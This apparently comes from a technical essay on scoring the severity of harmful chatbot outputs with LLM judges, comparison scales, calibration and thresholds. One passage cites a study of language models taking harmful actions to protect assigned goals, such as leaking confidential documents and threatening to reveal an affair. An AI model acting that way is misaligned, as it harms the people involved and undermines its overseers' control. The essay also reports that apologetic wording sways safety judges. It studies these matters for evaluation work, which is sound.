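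This is probably the best current evidence for absolute ratings, but it lacks data on the most severe text, where severity studies most need it. To protect the human raters, Vaugrante and Hagendorff left out the most toxic sentences they had generated, so the results don't show whether the models would have separated a very toxic sentence from an appalling one.

### Ranking harmful outputs

Models may also rank the severity of outputs differently than people do. Atil, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Rank the Harmfulness of Smaller LLMs?*, gave three small language models 984 prompts likely to elicit harm. Pairs of graduate students ranked the three answers to each prompt from least to most harmful, and gave a 0 to any answer that was not harmful. The criteria covered discrimination, offensive content, leaks of personal information, and encouragement of violence, crime or bullying.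 Three larger models then did the same task with the same criteria.

The team measured agreement with rank-biased overlap, a score from 0 to 1 based on how many items two rankings share in first place, in the top two and so on. The large models scored 0.53 to 0.60 against the students and 0.70 to 0.79 against each other. On 85 prompts that two experts also ranked, the students scored 0.66 against the experts, and the models scored 0.44 to 0.57.

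These figures are hard to interpret as levels of accuracy. Two random orderings of the same three items overlap by 0.67 on average if every depth counts equally, and the zeros for harmless answers change that baseline. The figures are safer for comparing one pair of annotators with another. In that comparison, the models resembled each other more than they resembled people, which supports the worry that the Swiss study's three judges shared biases. The models also called fewer answers harmful than the students did. All three models are from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

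### What sways a comparison

Comparing two texts draws attention to whatever differs between them, including irrelevant differences. Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, found that language models favored long answers and an authoritative tone more strongly when they compared answers than when they rated each one alone. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, took pairs of chatbot answers and rewrote the one the judge liked less to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The judge's preference then changed in about 35% of cases when it compared the answers and 9% when it rated them.

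In another test, both answers followed every formatting instruction, so the correct verdict was a tie. The two answers received the same rating in 85% to 93% of pairs, but judges that compared them declared a tie in only 2% to 7%. The ratings may be stable partly because they are coarse, and a coarse scale may miss small real differences as well as irrelevant ones. Even so, an evaluator who forces a judge to choose between two equally severe texts should expect the choice to depend on style.

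In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) had 11 language models judge which of two answers was safer, on topics that included self-harm and toxicity. In one test, they paired each answer with a copy that added an opening apology and a statement that the chatbot could not respond. GPT-4 Turbo favoured the apologetic copy by a net 97 percentage points, although the harmful content was identical, while Command R favoured the original by a net 49 points.

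In more realistic comparisons, between answers from two different models, adding the apology changed how often a model won by up to 15 percentage points. Swapping the order of the answers changed it by up to 29 points. Making an answer longer without changing its meaning changed it by less than 2.5 points, so length may matter less for judgments of safety than for judgments of quality. Panels of carefully chosen judges were more robust but not immune. The judges that agreed best with people were not necessarily the most robust, so a check against human labels can miss a judge's sensitivity to these changes.

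For distressing text, the apology effect is a serious concern. A chatbot that says "I'm so sorry you're going through this" and then describes how the person may die could get a lower severity score than one that gives the same description without the sympathy. The lower score might be right if the opening makes the description less distressing, but the evaluator should add the same sentence to a sample of outputs and check how far their scores move.

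None of these experiments varied how graphic the wording was, so they don't show whether it sways the judge, which would matter a lot for severity. Atil and colleagues give one suggestive case, in which Llama judged answers to a question about how to rob someone. It ranked an answer that only set the scene as the most harmful, ahead of one with practical details such as how to approach the victim. An evaluator could test for this effect by rewriting a set of outputs in both clinical and graphic language and checking which versions the judge picks as more severe. Whether favoring graphic wording is a bias depends on the dimension being measured. Gory detail is part of what makes a text upsetting, but it doesn't make a set of instructions more dangerous.

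Asking each question in both orders gives a rough idea of how often a judge errs. Li (2025), in *Estimating the Error of Large Language Models at Pairwise Text Comparison*, supposes that the judge is wrong with probability ε each time, independently. Then

P(both answers right) = (1 − ε)²

P(the answers conflict) = 2ε(1 − ε)

P(both answers wrong) = ε²

Asking a judge about each pair in both orders reveals where its answers conflict, but not where it is wrong both times. Li estimated error rates for six models asked which of two texts was better. For slogans, poems and abstracts, most of the estimates were below 20%. The estimate for GPT-4.1 mini on short poems was 13%, which implies conflicts on about 23% of pairs, but its answers conflicted on 39%. A single error rate evidently doesn't describe this judge. Errors are probably concentrated on poems of similar quality, as they would be under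 the Bradley–Terry model, so an average error rate is a poor guide to any particular pair.

The best defence of comparisons is that many of these errors cancel out. *Correct Looks Better* (Remeli and Hardt, 2026) converted five tests with known answers into open questions and had a language model compare the answers of 10 to 27 models without seeing the solutions. On four of the five tests, the Bradley–Terry ranking from these comparisons had a rank correlation of over 0.9 with the models' true accuracy. Correcting for style made little difference, even though both answers were right or both were wrong in 58% of the comparisons. When the judge could correctly answer only 4.9% of the questions on the hardest test, its comparisons put 20% of model pairs in the wrong order, compared with 38% when it marked each answer right or wrong. With a strong judge, marking each answer was slightly better.

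But Remeli and Hardt ranked whole models, each of which took part in hundreds or thousands of comparisons. A severity scale has to place single outputs, often with a dozen comparisons each. If an output opens with an apology that sways the judgment, the apology is present in every comparison of that output, so the error doesn't average out.

### Cycles and mixed dimensions

Comparisons can form a cycle, in which A is judged worse than B, B worse than C and C worse than A, because severity has several aspects. Suppose three replies have the following levels of cruelty, graphic detail and hopelessness, where 3 is the worst.

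| Reply | Cruelty | Graphic detail | Hopelessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 3 |

If a judge compares replies in pairs and picks whichever is worse on more of three qualities (cruelty, detail and hopelessness), the choices can form a cycle. For example, A may be worse than B on detail and hopelessness, B worse than C on cruelty and detail, and C worse than A on cruelty and hopelessness. No reply is then the worst overall, even though the judge has made no mistakes and would give the same answers every time.

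Cycles can also come from noise or from a preference for the first text. A judge that tossed a coin for every pair would produce a cycle in 25% of triples. Xu and colleagues found cycles in 21% to 23% of triples for GPT-3.5-Turbo, which is so close to the rate for random guessing that we can't infer anything about dimensions from it. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports that judges that wrote out their reasoning before comparing two answers were more accurate but produced more cycles.

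To find out what causes cycles, an evaluator can repeat the comparisons in both orders, which should remove most of the cycles caused by noise or position. If the remaining cycles vanish when the judge considers only cruelty, or only graphic detail, the original question mixed dimensions, and separate scales would be more accurate than one.

Severity may combine several aspects even when comparisons produce no cycles. A judge that always adds up the same aspects with the same weights will never produce a cycle, but different weights would give a different ranking. Ratings look tidier than comparisons because numbers always have an order and so can't form cycles, but giving each of the three replies above a 6 would hide the conflict between them.

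### When readers disagree

People disagree about severity more than about many other qualities of text. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's data, agreement between human raters, on a measure where 1 is perfect, was 0.86 for sentiment and 0.68 for toxicity. Some of this disagreement comes from differences in how people use numbers. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2026) proposes ways to measure how strongly the ratings of different demographic groups respond to the severity of a violation. Comparisons deal with this part of the problem well, because a reader who never rates above 5 and one who often gives 9s will still make the same choices if they rank the texts in the same order.

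When readers disagree about which text is worse, a single score fitted to their comparisons depends on how many readers pick each text, not on how much worse they find it. Suppose ten people rate how distressing they find two texts. X is a cheerful post about a new baby, which eight of them rate 1 and two who have lost a pregnancy rate 10. Y is a curt reply that all ten rate 2. X has the higher average, 2.8 against 2.0. In a comparison, however, eight of the ten pick Y as more distressing, and the Bradley–Terry model puts Y higher by ln 4, or 1.39. That difference would be the same if the two bereaved readers found X ten times as distressing.

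Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove a general result about this. If every pair is equally likely to come up and there are enough judgments, a Bradley–Terry model (with slight regularisation) ranks the texts by their Borda count, a quantity from the theory of voting:

B(i) = average over the other texts j of P(i judged more severe than j)

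A text ranks high if readers usually judge it more severe than the texts it is compared with, whatever the margin. Its Borda count is the average, across readers, of the share of other texts that each reader finds less severe. If a reader finds a text worse than 99% of the others, that reader's share is 0.99, whether the text seems slightly worse than the rest or unbearable. Extreme reactions therefore count for less than they would in an average of ratings.

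The two rankings agree if readers' opinions are spread the same way around each text's average. That may be roughly true of insults, but it is plainly false of texts like X, which are harmless to most people and terrible for a few. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the order of average severity from comparisons alone, however many there are. They point out that giving less weight to extreme reactions protects the result from a few people with very unusual views, but can also discount the people a safety test should worry about.

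The Borda count also depends on which other texts are in the set. If we add four texts that all ten readers put at 5, X beats each of them 20% of the time, because of the two bereaved readers, while Y never does. X's Borda count is then 0.20 and Y's is (0.8 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 5 = 0.16, so X overtakes Y although no reader has changed their mind about either.

Even this pattern can fail when an adaptive scheme chooses some pairs more often than others. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models*, studied comparisons between possible outcomes when a simulated robot pushes an object. When pairs were drawn unevenly, the Bradley–Terry order differed from the Borda order in 107 of 153 conditions. The setting is far from harmful text, but the two orders can also differ wherever readers disagree and pairs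 are sampled unevenly.

The simplest precaution is to record who made each judgment and fit separate scores for groups with different experiences. Where that is impossible, Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest fitting a range of scores to each text instead of a single number. They tested this on a dataset in which some people had compared chatbot answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. When they fitted the two sets of judgments separately, differences between the answers accounted for 89% and 77% of the variation in scores. When they combined the sets, the figure fell to 53%, a sign that the judges were not all answering the same question. For severity, a wide range would flag texts that judges disagree about, and the evaluator could report the upper end of the range as well as the middle.

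### The case for rating each text on its own

Absolute ratings take less computation than comparisons when the judge is a language model, because it reads each output only once. The difference is modest if the evaluator compares only some of the pairs. Remeli and Hardt needed only about two to five times as many comparisons as direct judgments. With human judges, comparisons may take less work than ratings, since best-worst scaling needed fewer answers for the same reliability. A model trained on comparisons, like the one in the table, can also score each new output in a single reading, though it might be inaccurate on outputs worse than any in its training data.

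For a large test, a sensible compromise would be to rate every output and then compare the highest-rated ones with each other, because the scale has too few levels to separate them. The comparisons should also include a random sample of low-rated outputs, in case the ratings missed some severe ones.

A harder objection to answer is that a rating means something by itself. A judge who chooses "Level 4: clearly harmful content" claims that the text is clearly harmful, but a Bradley–Terry score only places a text relative to others. Remeli and Hardt acknowledge that, for the same reason, their ranking cannot show that all the models are bad. The students in Atil and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, could mark every answer to a prompt as harmless by giving each one a zero.

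But judges may not follow a written definition. The large models in that experiment had the same written criteria as the students and still found less harm. Averaging ratings also gives an average severity only if a 10 stands for the same amount of distress to every reader, which nobody can assume. The objection shows that comparisons need reference texts of known severity, and that a Bradley–Terry score without them can't support a claim that an output is severe. It doesn't show that ratings have the fixed meaning their labels suggest.

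Ratings also have an advantage when the judge is a language model that sees one text per prompt, because a text's rating then doesn't depend on the other texts in the study. Human ratings are only partly independent in this way. Kiritchenko and Mohammad note that a person who rates a word has to place it relative to other words anyway, and people's standards drift with what they have seen. The example of X and Y shows how much the choice of texts can matter to a comparison scale, and comparing every text with a single reference makes the results depend on that reference instead. Xu and colleagues found that the ranking of chatbots changed with the choice of baseline chatbot, and that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to comparisons among all of them agreed better with human votes. An evaluator who uses comparisons should therefore compare every new output with the same varied set of reference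 texts, choose the pairs by a fixed rule, and publish the set and the rule.

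## Giving the scale a fixed meaning

Evaluators need shared reference texts because a score fitted to comparisons has no natural zero or unit. The three replies to someone waiting for a medical result scored −1.20, 0.18 and 1.02 with their average set to 0, and the last one described how the person might die. Suppose judges also compare three replies about a late parcel, one polite, one terse and one sarcastic ("As I said yesterday, it's late"). If their choices split the same way, the sarcastic reply, as the worst of its set, would also score 1.02, even though it would barely bother most customers.

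Adding a text can also move all the others. Suppose the evaluator adds a fourth medical reply, 3 units worse than the description of dying. The average has to return to 0, so the description's score falls from 1.02 to about 0, although nobody has changed a word of it. If outputs count as severe from a score of 1, it has stopped being severe. (In a real refit the gaps between the old texts would shift a little too, because the new comparisons also carry information about them.)

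The scale's unit depends on how consistent the judge is. Two judges might agree on the order of every text, but if one picks the worse of two replies 90% of the time and the other only 70%, the replies are 2.20 apart on the first judge's scale and 0.85 apart on the second's. A less consistent judge therefore makes the worst texts look closer to the rest.

### Frozen anchors

The simplest remedy is to compare each new text only with anchors that never change. *JP-TL-Bench* (Lin and Lensenmayer, 2026) uses this method to score translations between Japanese and English. Its anchors are 20 language models with stored translations of 70 passages. To score a new model, a judge compares each of its translations with the 20 stored translations of the same passage, which takes 1,400 comparisons and costs about $7. A Bradley–Terry model is then fitted to these results and the stored comparisons among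 the anchors. Each new language model is fitted separately, so it cannot affect another new model's score.

In a severity study the anchors would be single texts. Suppose three anchors have fixed scores of 0, 2 and 4, and a judge compares a new reply with each of them ten times. The reply is judged worse 9, 6 and 2 times, or 17 in all. Its score *s* is the value at which the model also expects 17 wins:

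10 × [1/(1 + exp(−s)) + 1/(1 + exp(−(s − 2))) + 1/(1 + exp(−(s − 4)))] = 17

The solution is 2.44, which gives expected wins of 9.2, 6.1 and 1.7. The standard error is 0.47, so the 95% interval runs from about 1.5 to 3.4. Scoring another thousand replies would not change this result.

The calculation keeps the anchors' scores fixed while it places the new text. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (Kargi and Salinas, 2026) does the same when adding a new model to a ranking. JP-TL-Bench differs slightly because it sets zero at the average of all 21 models in the fit, including the new one. A model 5 units above the anchors' average would therefore score 4.76. This shift hardly matters for a ranking, but it is safer to define zero by the anchors alone when measuring severity, where the distance from a fixed threshold matters.

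The anchors also have to be close enough to the new texts to be informative. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) ranked 22 models by the quality of their answers, using each model in turn as the only anchor, and found that the choice of anchor mattered about as much as the choice of judge. They compared each ranking with the one obtained by comparing every pair of models. Kendall's tau was 0.96 with a middling anchor, Gemma 3 27B, but only 0.82 with the strongest model, o3. o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so the results on those prompts did not help rank the others.

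A study of severe outputs should adapt this advice by choosing anchors that are middling among the texts the evaluator wants to tell apart, which means including several severe ones and a few that are worse still. An anchor of middling severity among all outputs would be judged less severe than nearly every bad one, so comparisons with it would reveal little about which is worst. Lin and Lensenmayer covered a wide range by choosing their anchors from nearly 200 models, with win rates about 5 percentage points apart, from roughly 2% to 96%.

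Even so, newer models have started to outgrow their anchors. Two Gemini 3 models each win over 97% of their comparisons when translating into Japanese, and both score 9.99 out of 10. The crowding is partly due to the formula that converts log-odds into a score out of 10:

score = 10 / (1 + exp(−(θ − average θ)))

On the bounded 0-to-10 scale, the step from 9.94 to 9.99 covers about 1.8 units of θ, a model's fitted log-odds score, while the step from 5.00 to 5.05 covers 0.02. A bounded score is easy to read, but it would hide the differences that matter in a study of the worst outputs, so evaluators should report the log-odds as well.

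Frozen anchors keep scores comparable only while the judge, its prompt and settings, and the fitting code also stay the same. Lin and Lensenmayer number their anchor sets like software releases, and a new major version means that its scores should not be compared with older ones. They also acknowledge that their default judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, is one of the anchors, and that language models tend to favour their own outputs. An evaluator of severity can avoid this bias by using only anchors that the judge did not write.

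### Described outcomes as landmarks

Frozen anchors make scores comparable, but readers still need to know how bad the anchors are. If every anchor is a reply about a parcel, a score above the top anchor only means that the text is ruder than the rudest of those replies. One way to show how bad the anchors are is to place outcomes that everyone understands on the same scale.

*Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, for example, measures the severity that one language model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, assigns to 18 harmful actions, such as leaking confidential documents or threatening to reveal someone's affair. The researchers added four reference outcomes to the list: making a person wait ten more minutes for a non-urgent online service, costing a person a month's income, causing a life-threatening injury, and causing 100 deaths. The model compared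 all 231 pairs of the 22 items, in both orders and with five wordings of the question. The researchers averaged the probabilities it gave to each answer and fitted a single Bradley–Terry scale to the averages.

The scale still has no absolute zero, but the landmarks make this less of a problem, because a statement such as "worse than losing a month's income, but not as bad as a life-threatening injury" stays true wherever the zero is.

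The scale predicted which item the model would pick as worse in 96% of the pairs left out of the fit. Dropping any one wording, or reversing the order of the options, barely changed the ranking (the rank correlation was at least 0.96). These checks show that the model's answers fit well on one line, but they don't show that people would put the items in the same places.

For distressing text, the landmarks could be reactions, such as being annoyed for a minute, crying, or being too upset to sleep that night. The judge would decide whether reading a given reply is worse for the person than having one of these reactions to something else. This is harder than the task in the study, where every item was a one-sentence description of an action. A judge might rate a vivid reply as worse than a drily described reaction just because it is vivid, so the evaluator should check how well the scale predicts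 new comparisons between replies and reactions, as well as between two replies.

Landmarks should also be comparable in severity to the texts. Judges would rate an outcome like 100 deaths as worse than every chatbot reply, so those comparisons would provide almost no information about where the replies belong on the scale.

### Mapping scores to expert labels

A more direct way to give scores a meaning is to have experts label some of the texts, and then estimate how the share they call severe rises with the score. Logistic regression assumes that the share follows an S-shaped curve:

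P(experts call the text severe) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + b × s)))

The evaluator chooses *a* and *b* to fit the labels. Isotonic regression assumes only that the share never falls as the score rises. Wherever a higher score has a lower observed share than the score before it, the method replaces both shares with their average. It repeats this until the shares never fall as the score rises.

Suppose experts label 20 texts at each of six scores.

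| Severity score | Experts call severe | Isotonic estimate | Logistic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| 1 | 20% | 15% | 11% |
| 2 | 10% | 15% | 21% |
| 3 | 40% | 40% | 36% |
| 4 | 70% | 65% | 55% |
| 5 | 60% | 65% | 72% |

The two methods agree fairly well here but differ for texts beyond the labelled range. For a text with a score of 7, the isotonic estimate stays at 65%, while the logistic curve rises to 92%. Neither figure is based on evidence about texts that bad. The experts should therefore label more high-scoring texts than a random sample would contain. This doesn't bias the map if the evaluator selects texts by score alone, because the map estimates the share of severe texts at each score, not the overall share.

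Sood (2026), in *From Scores to Signs*, treats the choice between the two methods as a practical one and uses them to map a judge's preference in a comparison to the probability that a more trusted judge would agree. The trusted labels must come from a separate sample. Sood warns that the map can fail when the mix of prompts changes, and that error margins calculated as if the map were exact are too narrow. An evaluator can allow for the map's uncertainty by refitting it on different parts of the labelled sample and seeing how much the results vary.

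Sood also reanalysed 480 chatbot answers that a cheap judge, GPT-4.1 nano, had scored for quality and GPT-5 had labelled. The cheap judge gave 61% of the answers the same score, 0.85, and its scores correlated only moderately with GPT-5's (0.39). When it gave two answers different scores, its ranking matched GPT-5's 74% of the time. Sood concludes that such a judge is more useful for comparing answers than for measuring their quality, but that wins in comparisons are not enough for anyone who needs an absolute safety threshold.

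If a score ranks texts badly, mapping it to human ratings cannot fix the ranking. *T-IMPACT* (Singh, Yadav and Singh, 2026) presents a dataset of 98,786 news items, most of which had an altered picture, caption or both. A formula scored severity, defined as how much the alteration would change a reader's interpretation, from features such as the importance of the altered object. Three people rated 500 of the items, and the team used isotonic regression to map the formula's scores to their ratings. The rank correlation with the ratings rose from 0.025 to 0.115. The corresponding figure for a person was 0.428, although the raters agreed only moderately with one another.

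The result was so weak because an isotonic map can merge two items into one level but never reverse their order. The average error fell from 0.330 to 0.258, but Singh and colleagues point out that this was partly because the map squeezed scores towards the middle, where most of the ratings were. A map that assigned "medium" to every text could also achieve a low average error. An evaluator should therefore check the rank correlation before fitting any map, and check it again among the high-scoring texts alone.

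### Finding a zero

Some scales have a meaningful zero. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026) fits a scale to language models' preferences among conversations and reports a point that separates good experiences from bad ones. The project calls this "functional" wellbeing and does not claim that the models are conscious. Williams's *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) reports that the team showed each model two transcripts, laid out as if it had taken part in them, and asked which had made it "more happy / less sad". Each model also rated single conversations from 1 (very unhappy) to 7 (very happy), with 4 as neutral. The two measures correlated at 0.47 on average across 42 models.

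In the Center for AI Safety's published results, legal and compliance tasks score just above zero (+0.13) and nonsensical input scores just below it (−0.04). Conversations with a user in crisis score −1.34.

Choosing the better of two conversations cannot locate the zero point between good and bad, because one can be better than the other when both are bad. An evaluator can instead ask whether each item is good or bad and find the score at which the answers split evenly. Another option is to ask whether A alone is better than A and B together. If it is, B is below zero.

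The zero on the wellbeing scale would be no use for text severity, because it concerns a model's stated preferences about whole conversations, while severity concerns the effect of a reply on its reader. For example, a kind and sensible reply to a user in crisis might not upset the user, even though the conversation is well below zero for the model. Williams also questions what the wellbeing scale measures, since the model's answers could reflect preferences, value judgments or role-play instead of states that function like pleasure and displeasure.

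People disagree about where zero belongs even on a scale of human wellbeing. The Happier Lives Institute's *Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes* (2026) discusses where on a scale from 0 to 10 a life stops being good and becomes bad. If the neutral point is 5, everyone who reports a 4 has a bad life, which is arguably too harsh. If it is 0, even a life of constant agony can't count as bad, because nobody can report a negative number.

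Wellbeing runs from bad through neutral to good, but severity starts at zero because a text can't be less than harmless. A weather forecast and a comforting message should both have a severity of zero. A judge forced to choose between them will still pick one, and the Bradley–Terry model will turn those choices into a gap between their scores. The scores of harmless texts can then spread far down the scale, even though the differences between them are meaningless.

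The natural zero for distressing text is the point at which it begins to upset the reader. To find it, the evaluator can ask people whether each reply would upset its reader at all, fit the logistic curve to their answers, and take the score at which half say yes, which is −*a*/*b*. This zero depends on the kind of reader and the dimension of severity, and it will normally be well below any threshold for a severe output. Setting it doesn't turn the scores into amounts of distress, because the unit still reflects how reliably the judge tells texts apart.

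### Three meanings of "calibrated"

Researchers may call severity scores calibrated because the scores match an outside criterion, because they accurately predict how often one text will be judged more severe than another, or because they stay the same when the judge or the date changes. Scores can have one of these properties without the others. For example, a judge that mistakes swearing for cruelty could produce stable scores that predict its own choices well but are a poor guide to how upset readers would be.

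To test the map against an outside criterion, the evaluator has experts label texts that were not used to fit it. If the map gives each of 40 texts a 65% chance of being severe, the experts should call about 26 of them severe. The test is worth repeating for different kinds of prompt, since probabilities that are right on average can be too low for medical replies and too high for jokes.

To test win probabilities, the evaluator similarly holds back some pairs, groups them by predicted probability, and checks the results. Texts given an 80% chance of winning should win about 80% of their comparisons. The evaluator also has to say whose choices the scale predicts, because a scale that predicts a language model's verdicts accurately may still be wrong about people's.

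Kargi and Salinas found that this is a common problem. They used eight language models to judge the quality of answers from 55 chatbots and compared the resulting ratings with ratings from human votes. The judges ranked the chatbots much as people did, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.98, but they exaggerated the distances by rating weak chatbots too low and strong ones too high. On a severity scale, the same error would make the worst texts look further from the rest than people think they are.

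Kargi and Salinas attribute most of the stretching to the practice of recording every verdict as a plain win, loss or tie, which treats a narrow preference like a decisive one. Their judges had marked both answers from 1 to 10 on several criteria, so they could use the average difference in marks, *d*, instead:

P(people prefer the first answer) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × d))

They chose β to fit human votes. For one judge, Qwen3 32B, β was 0.5, so a lead of 2 marks implied a 73% chance that people would agree, compared with 88% if β were 1. The average gap between predicted and actual shares fell from 14 percentage points to 3. Across all eight judges, using the corrected probabilities reduced the average error in the chatbots' ratings from 0.26 to 0.10 units of log-odds. The chatbots' order hardly changed, so checking only the rankings would not have revealed the original fault or the improvement.

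Scores can change greatly when the judge changes. Kargi and Salinas cite the Arena-Hard leaderboard, where Gemini 2.5 won 79% of its comparisons and ranked second with one judge, but won 49% and ranked eighth with another. The stated error margins, of 2 or 2.5 percentage points, did not reflect this difference between judges.

An evaluator who changes judges should therefore have the new judge compare the anchors with one another, refit the anchors' scores with the same anchor at 0, and compare the new scores with the old ones. The table shows two possible outcomes for four replies to the person waiting for a medical result.

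| Anchor | Old judge | New judge X | New judge Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brusquely tells the person to stop fretting | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Quotes grim survival figures | 2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Tells the person they deserve to be ill | 3 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| Describes how the person might die | 5 | 3.0 | 1.8 |

Judge X puts the anchors in the same order, but every gap is 0.6 times its old size. It is probably just less consistent than the old judge, so dividing its scores by 0.6 restores the old scale. Without that correction, a threshold of 4 would catch the description of dying under the old judge and miss it under judge X. Judge Y swaps the last two anchors, apparently because it gives more weight to cruelty than to frightening detail. Changing the zero or unit can't undo the swap, so judge Y's scores belong to a new scale. Real results will be less tidy, so the evaluator needs enough comparisons to tell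 a change of judgment from noise. The new judge should also rescore a sample of old outputs, in case it differs from the old judge on kinds of text that the anchors don't cover.

A judge can also become unreliable when only the material changes. When Kargi and Salinas moved from mostly English conversations to French ones, the differences in marks from two Qwen judges no longer predicted human votes well. One of the two judges reversed its verdict on 47% of pairs when the order of the answers changed. An evaluator can detect this warning sign without human labels.

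The other five judges that Kargi and Salinas tested did much better. Values of β from the first dataset worked almost as well as values fitted separately to the French conversations and to a newer, mostly English set. The error margins carried over less well. Intervals meant to contain the human rating 90% of the time contained it only 71% of the time on the newer set and 82% on the French one, until they recalculated the intervals' width using human votes from the new data. An evaluator who reuses an old calibration should therefore trust the scores more than the stated uncertainty.

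To test whether the scale is stable over time, the evaluator should rescore the anchors at regular intervals, even if the judge model's name hasn't changed, because companies can update models without notice. People's standards may change too. Rescoring with a fixed model version won't detect that, so some of the rescoring must use new human labels.

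## Where to put the threshold

Comparisons put texts in order, and a well-calibrated scale gives the distances between them, but neither shows where on the scale texts become unacceptable. Schools that mark essays by comparison have the same problem. A pupil might score 520, and according to No More Marking's *National statistics vs human judgement*, people usually first ask how such a score compares with a national standard.

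Someone therefore has to choose a threshold, and the choice depends partly on values. Zieky and Perie, in *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement*, point out that there is no "true" pass mark for a perfect panel of judges to discover. Equally competent panels will choose different ones. The method still matters, because a panel can choose badly, for example by misunderstanding its task.

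### A text that experts agree is severe

The simplest method sets the threshold at the score of an anchor. The evaluator shows experts the anchors without their scores, asks which ones are severe, and uses the score of the mildest anchor that nearly all of them call severe. Suppose the anchors are the four replies to the person waiting for a medical result, which scored 0, 2, 3 and 5. If nearly all the experts call only the last two severe, the threshold is 3, the score of the reply telling the person they deserve to be ill. Anyone can then see what the threshold means by reading that reply.

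The threshold depends too heavily on a few texts. The experts' real boundary could be anywhere between 2 and 3, but the method puts it at 3 because no anchor lies between them. Any error in the score of the anchor at 3 also moves the threshold by the same amount. More anchors near the boundary would help with both problems.

### Methods from educational testing

Examiners have several ways to set a pass mark, and evaluators can adapt them to set a severity threshold. Zieky and Perie cite research suggesting a panel of 10 to 15 judges.

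In the bookmark method, judges read test questions in order of difficulty and mark the point at which a candidate who only just deserves to pass would stop being likely to answer correctly. Humphry, Adie and colleagues (2023), in *Using pairwise comparison and ordered exemplars*, use a similar method for school pupils' narrative writing, with paired comparisons to put the samples in order before judges set the standards. For severity, experts would read outputs from mildest to worst and mark the first one they consider severe. They would then discuss their choices and mark again, and the median of their marks would be the threshold.

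The results of the bookmark method depend on how "likely" is defined. The method's developers chose a probability of 0.67. *The Choice of Response Probability in Bookmark Standard Setting* describes an experiment that randomly assigned experts to use either 0.67 or 0.80. The two groups set substantially different pass marks, although consistent judges using 0.80 would have placed their bookmarks at easier questions and arrived at about the same pass marks. Experts who read whole outputs don't have to imagine a candidate, but a question such as "Is this likely to distress its reader?" has the same ambiguity. The evaluator should state whether "likely" means half of readers or most of them. Experts may also assume that the boundary must be somewhere in the booklet, so they need to know that they can call every text severe, or none.

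In the contrasting-groups method, experts label a sample of outputs as severe or not severe without seeing the scores. The evaluator smooths the share labelled severe at each score and puts the threshold where the smoothed share reaches 50%, which is 3.75 for the logistic curve in the earlier example of 120 texts. Zieky and Perie recommend this method when judges can read the actual work, partly because it also gives an estimate of how often the threshold will misclassify outputs. But they suggest aiming for at least 100 cases in each group, so experts may have to label a great many texts if severe outputs are rare. Different ways of smoothing can also give different thresholds, so the evaluator should choose how to smooth before collecting the labels.

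Angoff's method asks judges to imagine a borderline candidate and estimate the chance that this person would answer each question correctly. The pass mark is the sum of these estimates. For severity, experts could imagine a text that only just counts as severe and estimate how often it would be judged worse than each anchor. Suppose the anchors score 0, 2 and 4, and the experts' average estimates are 95%, 75% and 25%. These add up to 1.95 expected wins. The Bradley–Terry model predicts that total for a text with a score of 3.0, so the threshold is 3.0.

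This method needs very few texts, but the estimates are hard to make. *Reconsidering the Cut Score of Korean National Medical Licensing Examination* calls it practically impossible to estimate how a borderline person would do on each question, and imagining a borderline text is probably no easier. Zieky and Perie advise checking the result against real performances.

Different methods often give different thresholds. On one rating scale for a simulated medical procedure, Angoff's method, the contrasting-groups method and a third method gave pass marks from 63.4% to 70.6%, according to *Establishing a minimum passing score for the rating scale in simulation training*. An evaluator who has the resources for two methods should use both and treat the gap between their results as part of the uncertainty.

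### A threshold based on costs

The 50% point makes sense if missing a severe text is exactly as bad as flagging a mild one. Often it isn't. Let C_miss be the cost of treating a severe text as mild, C_flag the cost of treating a mild text as severe, and P the probability that experts would call the text severe. Leaving the text alone has an expected cost of P × C_miss, and flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − P) × C_flag. Flagging is therefore the better choice when

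P ≥ C_flag / (C_flag + C_miss)

If P follows the logistic curve with constants *a* and *b*, the threshold is

t = (ln(C_flag / C_miss) − a) / b

For the 120 texts, *a* is about −2.87 and *b* about 0.765. If missing a severe text is as bad as flagging one that isn't severe, the threshold is 3.75. If missing one is twice as bad, the required probability falls from one half to one third and the threshold falls to 2.85. Zieky and Perie apply the same rule to exams. If passing an unqualified candidate is twice as bad as failing a qualified one, the pass mark belongs at the score where 67% of candidates are qualified. If it is three times as bad, the pass mark belongs where 75% are.

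Nobody has measured how bad misses and false alarms are for distressing text, so the people who set the threshold have to agree on how to weigh them. The rule is designed for deciding what to do with each text, such as whether to block it, and using it to count severe texts can distort the count. Experts called 40 of the 120 texts severe. The threshold that treats both errors as equally bad also flags 40, though not exactly the same ones, but the threshold of 2.85 flags 60. A company that considers misses twice as bad as false alarms may be right to block all 60, but it would be wrong to report that half of the texts were severe.

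### Percentiles and known shares

Evaluators can also decide in advance what share of texts will count as severe. *Technical Note* (2011), which deals with classifiers in general, defines a "rate-fixed" threshold as one that makes the share of positive predictions equal to a chosen value *r*. An evaluator who calls the top 5% of outputs severe is using *r* = 0.05.

Setting the threshold at a percentile of the tested outputs can't measure a tail rate, because the evaluator chooses the rate by choosing the percentile. Suppose a company tests 1,000 outputs and puts the threshold at the score that 50 of them reach. It then retrains the model so that every output scores 3 units lower. If it sets the threshold the same way again, the threshold also falls by 3 units and the rate is still 5%.

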